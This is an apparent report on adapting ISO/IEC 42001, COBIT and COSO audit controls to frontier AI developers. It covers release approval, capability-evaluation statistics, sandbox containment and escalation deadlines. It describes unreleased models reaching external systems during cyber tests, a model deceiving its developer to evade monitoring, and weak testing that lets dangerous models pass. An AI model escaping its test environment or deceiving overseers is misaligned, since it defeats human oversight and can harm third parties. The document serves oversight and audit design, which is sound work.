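An acceptance test shows whether a system does what its users want, while a safety review shows whether a model can do something that nobody should want from it, or that only a few people should be able to get from it. If a flaw-finding model finds 90 of 100 flaws that testers have hidden in a program, a security firm would gladly accept it, but in a safety review the same result may mean that the model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks.

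One could reverse the criterion so that the model passes if it finds fewer than, say, 30 flaws. This would fix the scoring problem but leave two other difficulties.

Testing an AI model for safety differs from testing an accounting system in how much reason the testers have to look hard. Customers who test an accounting system have to live with any faults they miss. When safety testers make a weak attempt to bring out a dangerous ability, they find little and the model passes, but the people who might suffer from the mistake take no part in the testing. A low score on such a test is therefore informative only if the company can show how hard the testers tried, which is a matter for the governance of evaluations.

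In a payroll project, the head of payroll signs off on the new system because she will use it every month. The nearest equivalent at a frontier AI developer is the head of the product, who wants the launch. If an auditor copied the practice unchanged, the person approving the release would be the one with the strongest reason to approve it.

ISO's guidance has some of the same bias. For A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, Annex B mentions acceptable error rates and a "target minimum performance level". Both set a minimum for how well a system performs, but a dangerous ability needs an upper limit. The guidance also includes a plan to evaluate a system for risks to individuals and societies, which a developer could use for tests of dangerous abilities. If the system fails its criteria, the company should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but the guidance doesn't require it to stop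 the release.

Acceptance testing works for the safeguards. The safety team has in effect ordered a filter that refuses requests for help with weapons, and it wants to know whether the engineers have delivered one. The safety team is therefore the user and should sign off on the tests. COBIT's BAI07.05 applies almost unchanged, although attackers will try things that no test script covers.

### From A.6.2.5 to an objective that an auditor can test

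Under ISO/IEC 42001 control A.6.2.5, a company must "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Two auditors examining the same launch could interpret much of this wording differently, but four additions make it testable.

The auditor first has to settle who approves a release. Annex B mentions "management approvals", which the head of product could give. Following COSO's principles 3 and 5, the auditor and the board agree on a safety officer who can stop any release, does not report to a product team and receives no bonus for launches. If the chief executive also has to approve, as at Anthropic, the rule must specify what happens when the two disagree. Here every release needs the safety officer's approval, and nobody else can give it on her behalf. The draft now reads: "The safety officer approves every model before deployment."

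The safety officer could still approve without reading anything, so the objective should also specify the evidence. She needs the final results of the safety tests, including those on the filters, and the written objections of anyone who reviewed the case. The results must come from the version that the company is about to use. The board should have approved the criteria for judging them before testing began, in line with EDM03, so that nobody can fit the criteria to the results. The draft becomes: "Before deployment, the safety officer compares the final test results and all written objections for the exact version to be deployed with criteria that the board approved before testing began, and records her approval."

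A control objective that requires a safety review "before deployment" should define deployment as the model's first use, which leaves a record on the servers. Otherwise, a company might count from the press release, even if selected customers had already been using the model for three weeks. Approval should also lapse when the model changes significantly. The developer has to define significant changes, which might include further training, a weaker filter, and new tools such as internet access.

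A case from Anthropic shows why the last addition, the list of covered uses, is necessary. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the August Risk Report, that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If "deployment" means only release to customers, an auditor could test every launch in that period, find each one compliant, and never discover the contractors' use. The covered uses should therefore include general release, limited release to selected customers, sale through other companies, publication of the weights, access for contractors, and any internal use other than the safety tests.

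The finished control objective reads: "A covered use of a new or significantly changed model may begin only after the safety officer has recorded her approval of that use. Before approving it, she must compare the final test results and all written objections for that exact version with criteria the board approved before testing began."

The safety review applies to each use separately. A model that is safe enough for 50 vetted security firms may not be safe enough for everyone, and staff use of the model to write training software raises different risks.

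To test the design of the controls, the auditor first asks the engineers who run the servers for every route by which a person or program can reach a model, and compares their answer with the access settings. Suppose there are nine routes, including the public app, a cloud company that resells the model, the contractors' platform and the research cluster. For each route, she looks for a step that blocks access until the safety officer has approved that version for that use. She then submits a slightly altered version of the approved model to a test copy of the release software to see whether the software rejects it. She also reads the safety officer's contract and the board's criteria, and checks that the criteria were written before the test results were produced. If eight routes have a block and the contractors' platform has none, the design is deficient, even if nothing has gone wrong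 there yet.

To test whether the control operated, the auditor uses the past 12 months of server logs to find when each version of a model first served each covered use. Suppose the logs show 60 first uses: 3 general releases, 45 changed versions, and 12 new internal or contractor uses. That is few enough for her to check every one for an approval from the safety officer that has an earlier date, names that use, and bears the same cryptographic fingerprint as the version on the server. She also tests every route to the model with a few requests that the filters should block, since an approval on file does not prove that anyone switched the filters on. In the contractors' case, a few such requests on the right platform could have exposed the gap, which even thousands of requests in the public app would have missed.

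For the three general releases, a specialist then repeats the review without seeing the safety officer's decision. If the two conclusions differ, the auditor asks the officer to explain hers from the notes she made at the time. A missing approval is always a failure, but a difference of judgement may not be. If the notes contain no reasons, however, the auditor has no evidence that the comparison took place.

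## Which objectives fit the governance of capability evaluations?

The safety officer who approves a release can compare the test results with the board's criteria, as the rules require, and still approve a dangerous model because the tests were weak. An auditor therefore also needs objectives for the tests, covering which capabilities the company tests and when, who sets the capability threshold, how hard the testers try to bring out a dangerous ability, how the company secures the test environment, who may change a test, and how the results reach the people who decide.

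### What developers and the EU Code already require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but they differ on which other risks they include. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, for example, while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Nine frameworks specify when or how often the company tests its models, but only seven state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

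Some companies test on a fixed schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and Microsoft checks its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's framework relies more on events to trigger tests, such as a plan to publish a model's weights or to let customers train it further. An auditor can check a schedule by comparing dates. Event triggers can catch changes between those dates, but only if someone has defined which changes count. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice use both approaches. They run light tests at trigger points defined by, for instance, time or the computing power used in training, and carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put the model on the market.

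Most thresholds are described in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic sets its threshold for automated AI research at the point where its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

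Numerical limits exist, but they tend to measure something other than how dangerous a model is. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to develop a full set of dangerous capability tests once its models scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark, so that score determines only when testing starts. The EU Code requires measurable risk tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. A threshold described in words gives the people who apply it a lot of freedom, so an auditor should look for a document that predates the test results and explains which results would count as reaching the threshold.

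OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation with the model's highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps). It treats the result of any single effort as a lower bound on what the model can do. Microsoft bases the testers' resources on those of the attackers it has in mind. The EU Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, including measures against models that deceive their testers.

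A cyber test at the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates how much a time limit can affect an evaluation's result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with fairly strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the testers had stopped every run after 40 hours, at least six of the 11 would have counted as failures and the score would have been 45% or less instead of 100%, even though many attackers could spend $429 and two days on an attack.

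### The catalogues compared

The ratings below have the same meaning as those for the safety review.

| What the company has to govern | Closest entries | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities to test, and when | ISO A.6.2.4, COBIT BAI07.03 | Usable once content is added | The list of capabilities and the triggers |
| Who sets the threshold | ISO A.6.2.4, COBIT EDM03 | Usable once content is added | ISO requires criteria but names nobody to set them, and COBIT's board considers risk to the company |
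| Elicitation | ISO's guidance on A.6.2.6 | No suitable entry | It aims at normal conditions of use, not at an attacker's best effort |
| Test environment | COBIT BAI07.04 | Usable once content is added | Containment of the model itself |
| Who may change a test | COBIT BAI06, ISO A.6.1.3 | BAI06 is usable as written if the register of changes includes tests | ISO's guidance mentions change control without describing it |
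| How results reach the decision | COSO principle 13 | Usable once content is added | What a test report must contain |
| Whether all of this works | COSO principle 16, COBIT APO11 | Principle 16 is usable as written, APO11 once content is added | APO11 needs quality standards for evaluations |

Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria. The guidance, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it, suggests test methods, a choice of test data, an evaluation plan and a decision on how often to evaluate. This is a sound outline for a programme of capability evaluations, and it would be easy to fault a developer that had no such plan.

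Two parts of the guidance are unsuited to tests for dangerous abilities. One is that the test data should represent the "intended domain of use", whereas a test for cyberattacks has to represent a use that the developer wants to prevent. The other allows a company to list acceptable reasons for a system's failure to reach its minimum performance, such as blurred images in a vision test. This is reasonable when people want the system to work. But in a test of hacking ability, a low score explained by a crashed tool or a short time limit is a reason to repeat the test.

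Clause 9.1 may be more useful to an auditor than A.6.2.4, because a company cannot exclude it. It requires the company to determine methods of measurement and analysis, "as applicable, to ensure valid results". There is a good case for applying the clause to capability evaluations, because the standard's definition of performance includes results achieved by using AI systems. However, a company could argue that the clause concerns only the management system.

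COBIT is more concrete about the plan. BAI07.03 calls for a test plan that sets out roles, entry criteria and exit criteria, and for the relevant people to approve it. Entry criteria are the conditions for starting a test, which for a capability evaluation could include the right model version, working tools and a checked environment. Exit criteria define when the test is complete, for example when every planned run has finished or has a written explanation of why it didn't. At a frontier developer, the safety officer should approve this plan instead of the head of product.

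Under APO11, Managed Quality, a company sets quality standards for its work, reviews the work against them and improves it. The customer's requirements come first, so an auditor has to ask who the customer of an evaluation is. The evaluation team's customers are the safety officer and the board, who need to know what the model can do, rather than the product team's customers, who buy it. Once the developer accepts that, APO11 supports useful routines, such as having a second tester regrade a sample of the answers.

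The standards themselves can come from research on evaluation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every evaluation for validity (whether it measures what it should), reliability (whether repeated runs agree) and reproducibility. It discards a benchmark if contamination, the overlap between its questions and the model's training data, reaches 0.40. A few critical measures override the rest, so that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for a bad one. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets the lowest safety rating. The paper acknowledges that the scheme still needs trials in practice. Contamination also usually raises a score, so discarding a contaminated high score for a dangerous ability could remove a warning, and the developer should replace the test before clearing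 the model.

COSO's principle 13 applies to how test results are reported to decision-makers. The information people use to operate controls should be, among other things, correct, sufficient, timely and verifiable. A message to the safety officer that reads "cyber: below threshold" is timely, but she can't verify it. She needs the number of tasks and how many the model solved, the uncertainty in that figure, the settings and time limits, the runs the team left out, and any known errors.

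COSO's Principle 16 calls for ongoing and separate evaluations of a company's controls, not of its models. It can be used as written to check whether the evaluation team does its job. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes something close to this arrangement, in which the company runs frequent automated tests and experts conduct "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. The automated tests examine the model, but the part of a deep dive that examines the tests is a separate evaluation in COSO's sense.

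### A score of 22 out of 50

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 hacking tasks and has set the threshold at 50%. The model solves 22 tasks, or 44%. The control requires an analyst to compare the score with the documented criterion. She records "below threshold", and the auditor confirms that 44% is below 50% and passes the control.

The 50 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the company could have set, however, and with another 50 the same model might have solved 19 or 26. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of samples. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the formula

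(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.44, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 31.2% to 57.7%, and the threshold lies well inside it. A model that can solve exactly half of all such tasks would score 22 or lower about 24% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a model on either side of the threshold, and they do not justify the analyst's recorded conclusion of "below threshold".

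The whole interval would lie below 50% only if the model solved at most 18 of the 50 tasks. With about 270 tasks, a score of 44% would be low enough. Other standard methods, such as an exact calculation or a one-sided upper limit, give a maximum of 17 or 19 tasks, so a team that picks its method after seeing the score could sometimes pick one that gives the conclusion it wants.

None of the three catalogues requires a confidence interval. The developer in the example has the documented criterion that A.6.2.4 requires and the plan with a clear exit criterion that BAI07.03 requires. An auditor could object under ISO's clause 9.1 that the method does not ensure a valid result, or under COSO's principle 13 that the information is insufficient. Both objections are reasonable, but the auditor would have to argue for them. Raza and colleagues, however, explicitly say that every score should have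 a confidence interval.

Even a narrow interval would cover only the random variation from choosing tasks. If ten of the 50 tasks are variations on one security flaw, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. If the elicitation was weak, the whole interval is too low. If the model solves a task in 20% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. In hacking, the attacker usually notices when an attempt has worked, so a test that allows one attempt per task can greatly understate the danger.

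### An objective for inconclusive results

A first draft could read: "A model counts as below a capability threshold only if the 95% interval for its score lies entirely below it." Under this rule, the score of 22 out of 50 would not count as below the 50% threshold. But the test team could still add tasks until the interval happened to fall below 50%, or leave out a run in which the model did unusually well. The method, the tasks and the rule for excluding runs must therefore be fixed before testing.

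The draft also has to address how much effort goes into testing, since a test of 1,000 tasks done with little effort would meet it. The natural standard is the company's threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and with what resources. If the threat model includes criminals with $10,000 and a month, a test that stops after a day and $50 does not cover them.

Finally, the developer needs a rule for inconclusive results. It could treat the model as safe until further tests prove otherwise, or as dangerous until they clear it. The second rule is better for severe harm, because a mistake then leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of an attack. The finished control objective reads: "The company treats a model as having reached a capability threshold unless an evaluation shows with 95% confidence that it has not. Before testing begins, the safety officer approves the tasks, the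 statistical method, the rule for excluding runs, and a level of elicitation that at least matches that of the attackers in the company's threat model."

OpenAI did something similar after determining on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security measures for work involving the model. It did not announce that it believed Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, after further tests.

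Under this rule, the developer would often apply safeguards that its own threshold does not require, because a 50-task test would clear a model that truly solves 44% of such tasks only about one time in six. The developer would need roughly 540 tasks to clear such a model four times out of five. That is feasible for short exercises, but the British institute spent five months on the network that GPT-6 Astra broke into, and nobody will build hundreds of those. Repeated runs do not solve the problem, because they measure success on only one network. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate on that network above about 78% at 95% confidence. Where a developer has only a handful of large tests, a written judgement by experts must replace the 95% figure. The default can stay the same, with the developer acting as if the model has reached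 the threshold unless the experts can rule that out.

To test the design, the auditor can enter an invented result of 22 out of 50 into the reporting process and see whether it is reported as "below threshold". She also checks whether a member of the test team, acting alone, could change a task or a time limit after the safety officer has approved the plan.

Suppose the developer ran 24 evaluations in the past year. To test operation, the auditor takes the list of runs from the computing logs, because the team's report may omit runs it abandoned. For each evaluation, she checks that the approval came before the first run, that the report accounts for every run, and that the interval is correct. This takes a few minutes per evaluation once she has the data.

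Elicitation is harder to check and requires reperformance. The auditor could pick three of the 24 evaluations and give outside specialists two weeks to get a higher score from the same model, using only tools that existed at the time of the original test. If the model solves 24 tasks for the specialists and solved 22 for the company's testers, chance could explain the difference. If it solves 31, the company's testers probably made a weaker attempt than a competent attacker would, even though their paperwork is complete.

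### Agents that left their test environments

Trying hard to bring out a model's hacking skills during testing also creates risk. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI then paused the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later introduced stronger isolation, designed to prevent a single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

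COBIT's BAI07.04 is the existing objective that would have applied to these incidents. It calls for a secure test environment that represents real conditions of use and cannot interact with live systems. An auditor who found a route from the test environment to the internet could have reported it under this practice before any model used the route.

However, ISACA wrote the practice for software that does not look for a way out of its test environment. In an ordinary project, a new payroll system might send real payments during a test because someone left a connection open. An auditor can be reasonably satisfied after checking the settings and finding the connection closed. A model in a hacking test is instructed to get past defences and may find a route that the settings do not show. The auditor therefore needs evidence that skilled people, or another model, have attacked the environment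 from inside. The practice also protects the company's own live systems, whereas these incidents affected other people's. ISO's guidance does not fill the gap, since its examples of AI security threats are all attacks on AI systems rather than by them: data poisoning, model theft, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct its training data.

An extended version might read, "A model under test cannot reach any system outside its test environment, and if it does, the run stops automatically." OpenAI has since published measures of this kind. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training without an internet connection, an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An auditor could test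 the last two by running a harmless program that tries to contact a server outside the environment, then timing the stop. In the most detailed US government guidance on the subject, agencies led by CISA and the NSA urged developers to harden the isolated environments in which they test models, as *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October. The guidance is voluntary, but an auditor can use it to add content to BAI07.04.

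The practice's two main requirements conflict here, because removing internet access makes the test safer but less representative. Real attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may score lower than it would in their hands. A simulated network or a stored copy of the websites and software the model would need can reduce the conflict. Where some conflict remains, the test report should state which tools the model lacked, and the safety officer should take this into account when interpreting a low score.

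### A setup error in the British test

When the AI Security Institute published the results of its cyber test in December, it disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra network access at the start. This too falls under BAI07.04, because the environment differed from the one the testers had planned. BAI07.03 is also relevant, because checking the starting access against the plan, as an entry criterion, could have caught the error before the first run.

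Extra access makes a network easier to break into, so the error may have made the models look more capable than they are. It probably does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt, and if its runs had the same error, the extra access alone was not enough. The institute could settle this by repeating some runs with the correct setup.

An error that inflates a capability score can cause a false alarm, which wastes money and time. An error that lowers the score, such as a missing tool, can lead to a dangerous model being cleared. People are also less likely to find the second kind, because a team waiting to launch has good reason to look for mistakes behind a high score and little reason to question a low one. The same setup check should therefore apply before every run, whatever result anyone expects.

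COSO's principle 13 applies once someone has found an error. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model later that month, before the institute published its results on 1 December. An auditor at OpenAI would want to see what the people who approved the launch knew of those results at the time, and whether they knew about the setup error. Corrections can also come from the developer's own tests. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log of the model's safety report. If a developer corrects a score that supported a release, it should send the new figure back to the safety officer, who then records whether her approval still stands.

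## Which objectives fit escalation?

A corrected score helps only if it reaches the safety officer while she can still act on it. Safety information reaches decision-makers at a frontier developer by at least three routes: evaluators report a test result that crosses a threshold; an employee raises a concern, sometimes about their own boss; or somebody notices an incident, which the developer may have to report to users or the authorities. The law sets deadlines for reporting incidents and gives some protection to employees who raise concerns, but it covers very little about test results.

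### A test result that crosses a threshold

Under the developers' frameworks, results go to the people who take part in the safety review. Google DeepMind also aims to inform government authorities if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety. OpenAI's framework specifies the order of its steps but sets no time limits between them, and the company's staff may already be using the model when the result arrives.

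The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, sets the same interval, but the state must agree to any other schedule. An alarming result from early January might therefore not reach either state until the end of March. Neither law sets a deadline for telling the company's own safety officer.

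COBIT's APO12.06, on responding to risk, is the closest match for escalation in the catalogues. Under this practice, a company prepares, maintains and tests plans for serious incidents, and ISACA says those plans should include "pathways of escalation across the enterprise". The practice covers incidents in development as well as in operation, so it can apply to a model still in training. Because the company has to test its plans, an auditor can ask for the record of the last test.

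The trigger for escalation in this practice is an event that may cause "serious business impact". A high score on a hacking test has no such impact on the day it appears, and may increase sales, so the developer has to add its capability thresholds to the list of triggers. It also has to add recipients, because ISACA's chart of roles for this practice includes the chief risk officer and a risk committee but not the chief executive or the board.

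COSO's principle 17 covers deficiencies in controls, so an auditor can use it when evaluators run a test badly. If a sound test shows that a model has reached a threshold, the control has worked, and the auditor can use principle 14, on internal communication, instead.

### An employee who raises a concern

OpenAI's framework lets any employee report suspected violations of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate the reports. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a way to reach the board if the report was about that officer.

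SB 53 turns part of this into law. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers. The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

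If an evaluator reports a danger in March and loses her job in May, she has to show in court that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report, or the response to it, with an officer or director accused in that report.

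The protection has two weak points. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, but that law covers reports of violations, so a product engineer who sees a danger that breaks no rule has less protection than an evaluator. Second, concerns have to reach the directors only once a quarter. A concern raised on 5 January about a launch on 12 January could reach them in March without missing the deadline.

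New York offers less protection for whistleblowers. The final act omits the protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The signs of such a culture listed in the code include internal reporting channels, yearly information about the company's whistleblower policy, and a ban on retaliation.

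The catalogues are at their most specific here. Control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for reporting concerns about the company's role with respect to an AI system, at any stage of the system's life. The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces gives the process eight functions:

- Confidentiality, anonymity or both. A company that offers only confidentiality follows the guidance, but a large developer in California needs anonymity as well.
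- Access for employees and contractors, with active promotion. This is wider than SB 53. The contractors who used Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters are the kind of people who might notice such a gap first.
- Qualified staff. Someone who usually handles harassment complaints may not be able to tell whether an evaluator's complaint about weak elicitation is justified.
- Powers to investigate and resolve. An auditor can check whether the investigators can open the evaluation logs without asking the head of research for permission.
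- A way to report, and to escalate to management "in a timely manner".
- Protection from reprisals, for the people who investigate as well as for those who report.
- Reports that feed into the management system and, where appropriate, go to management, without exposing the person who spoke up or the company's business secrets.
- A response within an appropriate time. California's monthly update is a figure that a company elsewhere could borrow.

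An auditor could build a good test programme from this list, but the control requires only that a process exists. The auditor should therefore ask the company to adopt the eight functions as its own requirements, which the company's internal audits would then have to cover.

### An incident that must reach users or authorities

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four:

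- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

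The deadlines differ between the two laws, and the EU's Code of Practice has its own:

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
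| Both state laws | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | The same |
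| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. A developer that investigates for three weeks could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it reached a conclusion, and that California's 15 days start then. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the 72 hours start once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The law firm Wiley writes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a developer that has warned the police within 24 hours must still report to the state within 72 hours. The new office may also write reporting rules, for instance on information provided after an incident.

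The state definitions of a critical safety incident are narrow. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident in California or New York, although a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it. A model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server may also fall outside the state definitions if it injures nobody and deceives nobody. A developer that copied the legal definition into its internal rules would escalate only after serious harm had occurred, so internal rules should trigger escalation much earlier.

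Control A.8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts to it. Interested parties include anyone the company's activities affect, so a hospital that traces an attack to a developer's model should be able to report it without being a customer. An auditor can test this in an afternoon by trying to file such a report without an account.

Control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users, so it would not require the company to tell the hospital anything. The guidance leaves it to the law and contracts to determine which types of incident must be reported, when, and to which authorities. A.8.5 fills part of the gap by requiring the company to determine and document what it must report to other interested parties, including regulators. An auditor would expect that document to include the deadlines from the table above.

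COSO's principle 15 covers outside communication in general. For generative AI, Emett and colleagues suggest that companies proactively contact outside parties such as customers, partners, regulators and investors about a significant issue. Their examples do not include members of the public harmed by a model.

COBIT's DSS02, on incidents, is the most practical of these entries. The company defines incident types and escalation rules, logs every incident, brings in specialists and the appropriate level of management, and tracks each escalation until somebody has resolved it. These steps transfer well to a frontier developer, but DSS02's priorities do not. It aims to restore normal service, and it ranks incidents by business impact and urgency under the company's service agreements. When a user gets past a weapons filter, the service is still running normally, and the right response may be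 to interrupt it. COBIT also has staff confirm that the affected users are satisfied before closing an incident. That check doesn't work when the user wanted the harmful output, such as instructions for a nerve agent, so the safety team should confirm the closure instead.

DSS03 covers problems, which COBIT defines as the underlying causes of incidents. Staff compare incident reports, look for root causes and keep one catalogue of open problems. This can reveal dangers that no single report would show. For example, five small filter failures in five product teams might each look trivial, but together reveal one technique that works against all the filters. The risk is that DSS03 also lets a company rank solutions by a cost-benefit case and close a problem by agreeing with "the business" to handle it another way. That is sensible for an ordinary IT fault such as an unreliable printer, but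 an AI developer needs a rule that only the safety officer may leave a known way past a weapons filter open.

### The hours, the trigger and the recipient

The ratings for escalation have the same meaning as those for the safety review:

| Route | Entry | Rating | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | COBIT APO12.06 | Usable once content is added | Capability thresholds as triggers, and recipients above the risk committee |
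| Concern | ISO A.3.3 with its guidance | Usable once content is added | Deadlines, and a recipient outside management |
| Concern or test result | COSO principle 14 | Usable once content is added | Who runs each channel and how fast |
| Incident | ISO A.8.3 | Usable as written | Nothing essential |
| Incident | ISO A.8.4 | Usable once content is added | Deadlines, and people who are not users |
| Incident | COSO principle 15 | Usable once content is added | The authorities and their deadlines |
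| Incident | COBIT DSS02 and DSS03 | Usable once content is added | Priorities based on danger, and limits on what may stay open |
| Failed control on any route | COSO principle 17 | Usable once content is added | A deadline for each level of severity |

APO12.06, principle 17 and the guidance for A.3.3 all use the word "timely" without giving a number. This is defensible because a bank's fraud team, a hospital and a frontier developer need different deadlines, and any figure that suited all of them would be too long to be useful. But the catalogues' wording alone gives little basis for faulting a developer that defines "timely" as 30 days. Emett and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they advise companies to define who must hear about incidents "and how quickly", but they leave the figure to the company.

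A more awkward problem with A.3.3 is that its guidance sends concerns to management, even if the concern is that the chief executive ordered an engineer to bypass the release lock. Qualified investigators with real powers help, but if they report to the chief executive, the findings go to the person accused. A company could supply every detail the guidance leaves open and still have this problem.

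COSO directs escalation to the board, which oversees internal control under principle 2. The points of focus for principle 14 include communication with the board and separate channels, such as whistleblower hotlines, for when normal channels fail. Principle 17 calls for reporting deficiencies to the board, among others, as appropriate. Emett and colleagues add that oversight bodies should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and direct corrective action, and that they should receive reports of deficiencies with material impact, along with an action plan and timeline.

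This objective establishes where a complaint about the chief executive should go, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads it outside working hours. A hotline isn't really separate if the general counsel runs it and the chief executive sees its reports first. An auditor should send a test message through the channel and find out who opens it.

### From "in a timely manner" to an objective with a clock

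Applied to test results, ISO's phrase gives this draft: "Evaluators escalate serious results to management in a timely manner."

People can disagree about what counts as "serious", so the trigger should be something a computer can record. In the 50-task hacking test, a model counts as below the threshold only if it solves at most 18 tasks. Once it solves a nineteenth, it can no longer count as below the threshold, even if 20 tasks have yet to run. The escalation clock can start then, without waiting for the final report or anyone's opinion of it.

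GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to break into the British institute's test network, so a developer whose staff are already using a model that might have similar skills should make escalation decisions faster than that. Four hours is a defensible limit for cyberattacks. The company could allow longer for a slower danger, such as help with a biological weapon. The limit should start at the trigger and cover the whole escalation chain. If an evaluator, a team leader and a safety officer may each take 24 hours to pass on the news of an incident, the company can use up New York's 72 hours before anyone has written to the state.

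Here, "management" means the safety officer on duty, who can already stop a release. She will sometimes be asleep or on a plane, so she needs a deputy with the same authority. Appointing a junior colleague who can only take a message would repeat the failure of the August sign-off. The New York State Legislature takes a similar precaution for its own inquiries by requiring a large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact.

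If nobody answers an escalation and there is no default, people go on using the model, and an evaluator who wants to prevent this has to do so on her own authority. With a default, the access software withdraws the model after four hours without an answer. The default needs exceptions because the developer may be using the same model to monitor other models, and withdrawing it could remove a safeguard. The board should approve the exceptions beforehand.

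The finished control objective reads: "From the moment an evaluation can no longer clear a model, the safety officer on duty has two hours to record which uses may continue. If she records no decision, a deputy with the same authority has two more hours. If neither has decided after four hours, the access software stops every use except safety work that the board has exempted in advance."

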